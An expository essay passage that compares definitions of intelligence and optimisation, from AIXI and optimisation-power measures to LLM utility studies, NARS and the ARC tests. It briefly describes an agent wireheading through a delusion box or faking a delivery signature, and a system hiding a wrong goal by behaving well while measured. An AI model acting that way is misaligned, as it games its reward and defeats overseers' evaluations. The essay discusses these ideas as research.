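This does not solve the problem of the delusion box. A history records actions and percepts, and a utility function that looks only at the observations has the same weakness as the goal seeker. A utility function could instead penalise the action that reprograms the box, but only if the designer knew which action that was. Bill Hibbard developed another approach, which calculates utility from the agent's model of the world. An agent that wants parcels delivered would then predict that faking a signature leaves the parcel in the van. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box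 and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Applying this approach to AIXI is harder because its models are arbitrary programs, and somebody would have to specify what counts as a parcel in each of them.

The function u cannot be arbitrary either. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent may press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t brings a reward of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more cycle is always better, so there is no best policy, as with Hutter's worker who postpones his holiday forever. They therefore require u to be continuous, which means that the effect events after cycle t can have on a history's value shrinks to zero as t grows, and they prove that a best policy then exists. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition, but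 the goal of pressing a button infinitely often does not, because no finite part of a history shows whether the agent has succeeded.

### The value of an unfinished history

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts, which leaves some probability missing. This is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, keeping the rewards it has already collected. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one can equally well treat it as ignorance, because the program has stopped making predictions and anything might happen next. They then distribute the missing probability over histories that continue, in whichever way gives the policy the lowest value. This resembles the worst-case rule of infra-Bayesianism.

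If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise they can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the program stops before giving the reward. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on.

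| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Value if stopping means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The only possible rewards here are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after the program stops is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. An agent that assumes this continuation chooses the dangerous action. Negative rewards have the opposite effect. If the reward is −1 in every cycle, an agent that expects death when the program stops will seek death, because it ends the losses. An agent that assumes the worst continuation has no such incentive, because it expects the losses to continue.

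The pessimistic rule's one technical advantage is that, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate a policy's value ever more closely from below, which is not always possible under the death interpretation. This does not make AIXI itself easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Anyone who writes a utility function for AIXI must therefore also decide how much an unfinished history is worth, and the axioms of rational preference do not settle that choice.

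## What does it tell us about an agent to call it an optimiser?

AIXI is an optimiser by definition, but no formula defines a person, a squirrel or a language model. Calling them optimisers may mean that they should be judged by how well they maximise something, that they search internally for the best option, or only that they behave as if they were maximising something.

Optimisation as a standard is distinct from optimisation as a mechanism, even in noughts and crosses. A program that looks up each move in a table worked out beforehand may never lose, and so meet the standard, but it compares no options while it plays. Another program optimises at every move by searching every line of play, but it plays terribly because a sign error in its scoring steers it towards defeat. The Legg–Hutter measure and bounded optimality use optimisation only as a standard, since they rank agents or programs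 by their results, however those results come about.

The description "optimiser" fits both programs, but it also fits everything else. The first program behaves as if it were maximising its results, and the second as if it were maximising its losses.

### A reward for being a rock

Take any policy π and define the reward in each cycle as

$$r_k=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the agent does what }\pi\text{ would do}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

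Any policy π is optimal if the agent gets the highest possible reward in every cycle for following π. A rock, for example, perfectly maximises a reward for doing nothing. Unlike the earlier result that almost any policy is optimal under some prior, this one changes only the agent's goal, not its beliefs. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, arguing that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others.

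Calling something an optimiser is informative only if we can learn more from its goal than from the behaviour we derived the goal from. If a courier has taken the shortest route in one town, we can predict her route in the next. We can't predict anything new from the rock's reward, because we had to know the rock's whole policy to write the reward down. Several researchers have tried to define optimisation in a way that includes the courier but not the rock.

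### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It counts how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, and converts their share into bits:

$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one reached}}$$

An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. The courier with ten parcels can deliver them in 3,628,800 different orders, so any of the best 3,543 scores at least 10 bits. If one order is shorter than all the others, it scores about 21.8 bits.

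We must know how the agent ranks the outcomes before we measure its optimisation. If we could choose the ranking afterwards, we could put "the rock lies exactly here" at the top and credit the rock with as many bits as we liked. We also need a way to count outcomes, or to weight them if there are infinitely many. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees hits a small target among all possible temperatures, but it deserves no credit if the room would have been at 20 degrees anyway. The measure summarised in *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power* is therefore how improbable the result would be without the optimiser, so we must know what would have happened in its absence. Luck is also a problem, because one in 1,024 couriers who choose their order at random will reach 10 bits.

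In the discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant says the measure has little practical use. Another defends it against the complaint that it ignores how much computation a system uses, arguing that a system that spends all its time calculating will achieve little.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* starts from physical systems instead. In his account, an optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team building a house is one example, because if a storm knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again. A ball in a bowl also qualifies, since it returns to the bottom after every push, but the rock on a plain does not, because it stays wherever someone pushes it.

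Flint's definition treats the builders and the house as one closed system, so it does not need the boundary between agent and environment that AIXI presupposes. But somebody still has to choose the boundary of the whole system, the target states and which disturbances count, since an earthquake would stop the builders and a hard enough push would send the ball out of the bowl. The ball meets the definition without choosing anything, so the definition describes a tendency and does not identify anything that chooses.

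### Goals that predict behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of the same behaviour. The first treats the system as a device and describes which output follows each input, while the second treats it as an agent and describes the function it optimises. The contrast comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people explain planets mechanically and animals by their beliefs and goals. The paper uses Bayes's rule to calculate how probable each explanation is, and illustrates the method with objects that move around a simple grid.

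Suppose a robot in a corridor of 16 squares moves towards square 6 from each of the other 15. If the robot heads for one target square, and all 16 targets are equally likely at first, the probability of this behaviour is 1/16. If it follows an arbitrary direction stored for each square, the probability is 1/2¹⁵, or 1/32,768. If the two explanations were equally probable beforehand, the goal-based one is now 2,048 times as probable as the other.

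Suppose instead that the robot always moves right and stops at the last square. The goal-based explanation again gives this a probability of 1/16. But "always move right" is a very simple mechanism, and if a quarter of the devices we consider work that way, the mechanical explanation is about four times as probable. The rock's behaviour is simpler still, so attributing a goal to it doesn't help explain it. The result depends on which goals and mechanisms we consider and how much weight we give each at the start. As with AIXI's prior, a contrived choice of weights can reverse the result.

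In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a utility function predicts an agent's choices. For each level of expected utility the agent could attain, they find the policy that reaches that level while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. The agent's score is how much better the best of these policies predicts its choices than random guessing does.

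For instance, an agent might face a green and a red button that swap places at random, with a utility of 1 for pressing green. If it presses green 90 per cent of the time, its score is

$$1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.53\text{ bits per choice}$$

An agent that always presses green scores 1 bit. So does one that always presses red, because the definition includes the lowest attainable utility, and an agent that reliably avoids green is just as predictable. An agent that always presses the left-hand button scores 0, since knowing which button is green does not help predict its choice.

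However, the same agent would score a full bit if its utility function rewarded pressing left. To apply this measure, we need to know the utility function, or at least restrict the set of candidates, and we need a model of what the agent observes and how its choices affect the utility. If any utility function were allowed, the rock would again qualify as an optimiser.

### Do coherent agents have to be maximisers?

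A separate argument is meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will become an optimiser, whatever it wants. It relies on the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose someone prefers coffee to cocoa, tea to coffee and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10 pence to swap a drink for one she prefers. Starting with cocoa, she swaps it for coffee, then tea, then cocoa again, and has lost 30 pence.

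Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the rest of the argument as follows. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that are worse, by its own standards, than others it could have made. Advanced AI will tend to avoid such choices, so it will maximise expected utility and consistently steer towards the outcomes it favours.

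The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, sums up his reply in two premises: every behaviour maximises some utility function, and not every behaviour is directed at a goal. Maximising a utility function therefore does not imply having a goal in any ordinary sense. The woman with the cocoa, for example, maximises a utility function that ranks the history with three swaps highest. We can call her exploited only if we assume that she cares about drinks and money and not about the swapping itself.

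Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace likewise argues that coherence creates a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if it rules nothing out. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes. If the woman wants to keep her money, noticing the loss gives her a reason to change her preferences, and she will then pursue drinks and money more consistently. But a rock, or an agent that only follows a fixed routine, has no losses to notice, so the pressure can strengthen existing goals but cannot explain how an agent gets its first one.

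Not every departure from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leads to losses. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one as a judge might give up a well-paid judgeship for music, and later give up music for a badly paid judgeship. She can prevent this without ranking the two careers by refusing any option she likes less than one she has already given up. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes several confident statements that agents without a consistent utility function will behave self-destructively, and rejects the claim that theorems establish this.

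### What training by reward produces

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes a simpler argument for expecting optimisers, that reinforcement learning produces them because its training algorithm increases reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be one if it preferred the reward without the pizza. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent need not explicitly represent reward.

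Turner's argument, as he later clarified, applies to a family of methods called model-free policy gradients. These methods let a neural network try actions, then adjust its parameters to make actions followed by high reward more likely. The network may still learn to pursue something else that accompanied reward in training, such as the pizza. AIXI, by contrast, pursues the reward itself, which is why it would use the delusion box.

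*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI clearly belongs in that range, since it compares options by their predicted rewards. To find out what a system trained by policy gradients pursues, one has to separate reward from the task and watch what the system chooses.

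### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of large language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Since models do not always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ to each outcome, so that

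$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and the standard deviations 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose the first outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable the model, the better this formula predicted its answers. Circular preferences, like those of the woman with the cocoa, appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for answers chosen by coin toss. In more capable models, the utilities of lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

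Consistent answers are weak evidence of a goal. A program that always picks the shorter description would never have circular preferences, even though it has no goal. The free-form questions are a stronger test because the model has to produce the option itself, but they still show only what the model says. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could read a model's utilities from its internal activations with a simple linear formula. This suggests that the model represents how it ranks outcomes, but not that it searches for ways to bring them about.

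Critics have focused on the forced choice between two options. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. But a model with a very slight leaning may choose the same option every time and look decisive. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked about the same countries on a rating scale. A ranking appeared when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but the scores were more uniform across countries when it had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. On questions about stated preferences, models gave such answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time.

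The consistency has held up in later work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four domains, including animals and public policy. On average, these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and they predicted at least 88.9 per cent in every case. But the paper also found a gap between these preferences and what the models did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) inferred preferences from choices on realistic tasks and again found that more capable models were more coherent.

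An expected-utility maximiser also needs sound probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which reviews several such tests, cites a finding from the same year that language models do not apply Bayes's rule correctly, though training makes them much better at it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model with a stable ranking of outcomes may still fail to pursue them steadily through a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They divided a model's error into bias, the part that remains when one averages over repeated attempts, and variance, the scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as

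$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Four faulty thermometers in a room at 20 degrees show how the measure behaves. Where the table gives two readings, each is equally likely.

| Readings | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 18 or 22 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 or 22 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 19.9 or 20.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

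Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, errors were also more incoherent in those with more reasoning than the median than in shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

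Size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. They take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal, unless the training objective was wrong.

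*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure ignores the size of errors. The last thermometer in the table is extremely accurate but has the highest possible incoherence. A very capable system could pursue its aims effectively even if its rare mistakes were "incoherent". One of the researchers conceded in reply that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for the measure.

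The link with longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one. Answers reached through long chains would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it.

The two sides disagree most about hidden goals. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that a capable system with a wrong goal would usually have no reason to vary its actions, so its failures should be consistent, and inconsistent failures would be some evidence against such a goal. RobertM answers that a system hiding its goal would behave well while researchers were measuring it, and the few errors it made could be as random as any other system's. If so, the measure cannot detect the goal until the system acts on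 it.

RobertM also remarks that a rock would count as extremely coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, agrees that this is true of a broken model that always gives the same answer. But he replies that the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's behaviour with it.

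## Is intelligence better defined as learning under limited knowledge and resources?

Calling something an optimiser tells us little about how it came to do well. Three rival definitions put learning first. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and François Chollet as efficiency in acquiring skills. Michael Timothy Bennett defines it as the ability to generalise, and argues that software has no intelligence apart from the machine that interprets it. All three reject AIXI as the model of intelligence, without necessarily rejecting optimisation. A definition can differ from AIXI by omitting any quantity that ranks agents or actions, by choosing a different quantity, or by limiting how an agent may pursue it.

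### Wang's three conditions

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, says a definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. His own definition is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", where "insufficient" stands for three conditions. The system is finite, with a fixed amount of memory and processing power. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value if it comes late. It is also open, meaning an input may have any content, including an unanticipated question or a fact that contradicts its beliefs.

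Wang's conditions describe a system that never has enough knowledge or resources, and whose designer knew this from the start. A pocket calculator does not meet these conditions. It has very little memory, but it only has to do sums its makers foresaw, and it has enough memory for those.

Wang classifies theories of rational thought by whether they assume sufficient knowledge and resources. A pure-axiomatic system, such as Euclid's geometry, begins with all the knowledge it needs and can take as long as a proof requires. A semi-axiomatic system lacks some of the knowledge or resources it needs but can rely on the rest. A non-axiomatic system can't assume that either its knowledge or its resources are sufficient. The agents in the earlier sections also differ in which of these two assumptions they make.

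| Agent or theory | Sufficient knowledge assumed? | Sufficient resources assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ | Yes | Yes |
| AIXI | No | Yes |
| Bounded optimality | Yes, for the designer | No |
| NARS, Wang's own system | No | No |

AIXI fails the first two of Wang's conditions, because no finite machine can hold it and its formula ignores time. It does better on openness, because its mixture gives some probability to every possible series of percepts, so no observation can leave it without a hypothesis. But it has only one task, maximising reward, while a user can give Wang's system a new question or goal at any time. Wang does not think adding a time limit afterwards, as AIXItl does, can repair such theories. He thinks a theory has to assume insufficient knowledge and resources from the beginning.

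### How NARS revises a belief

Wang has built his definition into a program called NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It attaches two numbers to each belief. If w is the amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ the part of it that is favourable, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad \text{confidence}=\frac{w}{w+k}$$

where k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency records how often the statement has held, and confidence records how much evidence there is compared with the evidence still to come.

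Suppose NARS has four reports of a bakery being open on a Monday. The belief "the bakery opens on Mondays" then has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. A separate source reports one Monday when the bakery was closed. That evidence alone would give a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.5. NARS pools the two sets of evidence, so four of the five cases support the belief. The revised frequency is 0.8. The revised confidence is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is higher than the confidence from either source alone.

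A second closed Monday would lower the frequency to 4/6, or 0.67. If the frequency of 0.8 had come from 5,000 visits, one more closed Monday would hardly change it. No amount of evidence raises confidence to 1, so NARS can revise any belief it has learned.

A Bayesian can achieve much the same. When NARS has to choose between competing answers, it prefers the one with the highest expectation, which it calculates as

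$$\text{expectation}=\text{confidence}\times\left(\text{frequency}-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12$$

An answer with one favourable case out of one gets 0.75, and an answer with nine out of ten gets about 0.86, so NARS chooses the second. With k = 1, these are the probabilities a Bayesian would reach from one of the standard priors for an unknown frequency. The formula also shows that NARS maximises a quantity, though only among the answers it has found so far.

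The larger difference is in how NARS allocates processing time. It gives every task and belief a priority, works on each for a short while, and returns more often to those with high priority. It reports the best answer it has and may replace it later. Beliefs it rarely uses lose priority, and it deletes them when memory is full. The beliefs it uses for a question depend on what else it has been doing, so the same question can receive different answers at different times. NARS has no fixed list of options to search and no point at which its search is complete.

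### Effort and success

Wang's definition has had an unusual amount of support. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites a poll of researchers and engineers by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56 per cent agreed with it, more than with any of the other eight definitions. In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a series of commentaries on it. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, calls Wang's argument thoughtful but wants the field to include more. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, amends the definition to leave an intelligent system some discretion over how it adapts.

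In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) think Wang's definition captures many key components of intelligence, but they want success at tasks to count for slightly more, which is the point most relevant to optimisation. This change would bring the definition closer to how people speak of clever animals and human experts, and to research on reinforcement learning.

Wang answers this kind of objection by saying that adaptation refers more to effort than to outcome. As Chen explains it, an intelligent system makes the fullest use of its knowledge and resources but may still fail. A doctor who reasons correctly from misleading symptoms may lose the patient without having been stupid.

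Wang and Hutter agree that bad luck does not count against intelligence. Legg and Hutter made this allowance for the player who says yes to the thirteenth banknote. They disagree with Wang about how to recognise a good effort. For Hutter, the best effort is the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal prior. Wang needs another standard, or a system that tries hard and always fails would count as highly intelligent.

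In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) supposes that S(t) measures how well a system solves problems at time t, which he calls skill. He considers intelligence closer to S′(t), the rate at which this score changes with experience. An ordinary program starts each run in the same state, so its rate is zero however well it solves problems. In conventional machine learning, the rate is positive during training and then falls to zero. In NARS, adaptation never ends, and Wang treats the rate as roughly constant.

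Suppose a chess program scores 90 out of 100 every week, while a beginner rises from 10 to 60 in ten weeks. The program has more skill, and the beginner gains five points a week to the program's none. Wang argues that intelligence tests for people always worked this way, because the original intelligence quotient divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A child of eight who performs like a child of ten scores 125. (Modern tests have replaced this quotient with a comparison between people of the same age.)

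However, a rate of improvement is itself an outcome that one can try to maximise. Using it as a measure of intelligence also gives odd results at the top of the scale, because a system with a perfect score cannot improve. Chen adds that learning curves can cross. One student may learn quickly until she has mastered 90 per cent of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her at the end. We cannot tell from a single rate which of them is more intelligent.

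Wang gives these measurements little weight. Any test has to use particular problems, so he treats its result as one piece of evidence. He thinks comparisons between versions of NARS yield only a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked because each system does better in different environments. The Legg–Hutter measure, by contrast, assigns every agent a number. If no single quantity ranks the candidates, looking for the most intelligent one is not an optimisation problem in the sense defined at the start, although one can still rule out systems that are worse in every respect.

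However, Wang mostly constrains optimisation rather than replacing it. His 2022 report groups his own definition with Legg and Hutter's, as theories that evaluate a system by a general principle of rationality or optimality. He also recommends that designers make NARS use time and memory more efficiently. He rejects the assumption that anyone, agent or designer, could know the options and their probabilities well enough to calculate the best system. Bounded optimality still assumes that the designer could do this.

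Critics also find the definition too broad. Chen objects that if adaptation were enough, viruses that infect new hosts and tardigrades that survive freezing would count as intelligent. Wang can partly answer this, since he requires an information-processing system that learns from its own experience, and a tardigrade did not learn to be tough. The reply is weaker for simple animals that do learn, such as bees. Wang would have to call them intelligent to some degree, though many people would accept that.

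### Skill that money can buy

Chollet, a software engineer who created the machine-learning library Keras, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a given task by building knowledge into the system or supplying enough training data. The system's score on that task then reflects the developer's intelligence or budget. For example, a program that looked up the best reply to every chess position in a table would play chess perfectly, but the table would not help it play any other game.

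He therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. For a chosen range of tasks, and with one course of training for each, his measure comes to

$$\text{intelligence}=\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{weight}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

The weight expresses how much the task and the required level of skill matter. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task at that level. Generalisation difficulty is the part of this program that one could not derive from the shortest program that fits the training examples. If one could derive all of it, the difficulty is zero and success at the task is no evidence of intelligence. Prior knowledge is the part that the system contained before training. Experience is the relevant information in the training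 data that was new to the system when it arrived, so information that the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

In this example, the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, the difficulty is 0.5 and the weight is 1. All three learners end with the same level of skill.

| Learner | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
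| Well prepared | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.25 |

The slow learner has to see the same 500 bits three times. The well-prepared learner needs less experience, but it scores no higher because it started with more of the solution.

Chen criticises this definition for assuming unlimited data and computing power, but this seems to be a misreading. The sentence from Chollet that Wang quotes defines intelligence relative to "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty", and the measure is meant to discount unlimited data. Another of Chen's objections still holds. Studies show that children learn some things more efficiently than adults, so human intelligence would decline with age under this definition. Adults also begin with more prior knowledge, which lowers their score further under Chollet's formula.

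Like AIXI, the measure is incomputable and depends on the reference machine. Somebody must also choose the tasks and their weights, a choice Chollet makes openly. He argues that a test of general intelligence should cover the kinds of tasks people can do, since human intelligence is itself specialised. He also argues that the test should compare machines with people who have similar prior knowledge.

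Chollet's formula also leaves out computation. It counts only information, though he mentions efficiency in time and energy as possible additions. An agent that found the solution after a million years of calculation would score as well as one that found it in a second. Hutter regarded this separation between learning from little data and computing quickly as a key insight, but it is incompatible with Wang's definition.

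Chollet keeps optimisation in the sense that he still ranks systems by a quantity. He ranks them by how efficiently they use prior knowledge and experience to become good at collecting reward, rather than by how much reward they collect. The learner does not have to maximise this efficiency or have access to it, just as a chess program does not need access to its rating.

### The ARC tests

The measure is impossible to calculate for a real system, so Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that approximates it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in enclosed areas or continuing a pattern. The test taker must apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and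 how to count, and each uses a new rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games, all of which people can solve. The player receives no instructions and has to learn by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Since every action is a piece of experience, this scoring brings the test closer to Chollet's definition.

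| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best AI systems at release | Under 5% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best AI systems at release | Under 1% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose more than tenfold within nine months. A low score on a newly released test, whether of puzzles or games, is therefore a poor basis for predicting that AI systems will keep failing it.

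A score on the games also depends on the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and passes the model's actions back. A model can use only a limited record of past events, so a harness that stores a summary of earlier moves may raise its score.

Under Chollet's definition, a score on these tests measures skill rather than intelligence. The count of actions covers the experience a model gains during the games but not what it learned before them, which also belongs in the denominator. If developers had trained a model on thousands of similar games, its score could rise while its efficiency stayed the same, which is the problem Chollet warned about. A higher score could also reflect a large gain in efficiency. Telling the two apart requires knowing what relevant data the model was trained on, which the score does not show.

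The scores support a claim that motivated this definition, that skill on one test is a poor guide to skill on the next. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but three months later the best systems scored under 1 per cent on the new games, which people can solve. The scores could hardly refute the definition itself, because a definition does not make predictions.

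Wang counts making good use of limited memory as part of intelligence, though AIXI does not need to do this. But if the designers of a harness decide what is worth keeping in memory, the system is relying on their knowledge, and Chollet's measure would count that as part of the whole system's prior knowledge.

Wang criticised the original ARC because it relies entirely on vision and does not encourage a system to perceive patterns at several levels. He prefers dynamic tests, which track how a score changes as experience accumulates. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to such a test, although it still presents its games as grids.

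### Software and the machine that interprets it

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score near the bottom of the Legg–Hutter scale if its reference machine differs from the one used for scoring. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) starts from this result and treats it as a symptom of a more general mistake. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, just as a string of letters may be a word in one language and nonsense in another. A claim that a program is intelligent is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the machine.

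He calls the mistake computational dualism, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In AI, software has replaced the mind and hardware the body. An agent's success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the agent pursues its goals, so no choice of f₁ alone can guarantee success.

Bennett's argument is sound for programs but applies only loosely to AIXI, and he admits to abusing the notation. Once AIXI's reference machine is fixed, its policy is a definite mathematical function, not a program running on a processor. The reference machine determines the lengths of AIXI's hypotheses and therefore their prior probabilities, not how instructions are carried out. Leike and Hutter show that the resulting policy can be bad, but this is a problem with priors and would remain even if mind and body were the same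 thing. Bennett's wider point holds for real systems, since the same model can do better or worse depending on its harness.

His alternative draws on enactivism, the view in philosophy of mind that thinking takes place in the activity of a body in its surroundings. On this view, someone who multiplies with pen and paper is thinking partly with the paper. Bennett therefore starts from the possible states of the world rather than from a separate agent, and treats every fact as the set of states in which it holds. A body can register or bring about only some facts, which make up its vocabulary. A task consists of situations and the outputs that count as correct in each. An output is either good enough or not, and there are no rewards.

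### The weakest hypothesis

A learner sees some correct outputs and has to find a rule that also works in new situations. Solomonoff's method favours the shortest rules. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, recommends the weakest rule that fits the examples, meaning the one compatible with the most possible statements. He writes that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary".

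A short hypothesis is not always a weak one. "All things are blue crabs" is short, but it rules out almost everything. In one of Bennett's examples, the vocabulary allows six complete descriptions, and two rules fit the known cases. The first rule has one condition, which holds in two of the six descriptions. The second has two conditions, which both hold in four. A learner who prefers short rules chooses the first, and one who prefers weak rules chooses the second.

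Bennett compared the two preferences on binary arithmetic. Each example was an eight-bit string containing two two-bit numbers and their four-bit sum or product, so 2 + 3 = 5 became 10110101. There are 16 such strings for each operation. The program treated the bit at one chosen position as missing. It was then given a random selection of complete strings, found the weakest and the shortest rule that fitted them, and used each rule to fill in the missing bit in all 16. A rule counted as generalising if it reproduced exactly the right 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples given.

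| Operation | Strings seen, out of 16 | Weakest rule generalised | Shortest rule generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did better than the shortest in every row. In the first row the difference is well within the margin of error, and the largest ratio, five to one, is based on a few successes. The results for 10 and 14 strings are more convincing. Even when it failed to reproduce all 16 strings, the weakest rule came closer on average. With six examples of addition, it recovered 75 per cent of the correct strings, compared with 48 per cent for the shortest rule.

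Two operations on two-bit numbers cannot show which preference is better in general. To show that, Bennett relies on a proof that assumes all tasks are equally likely. He justifies the assumption by saying that any other assumption would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others.

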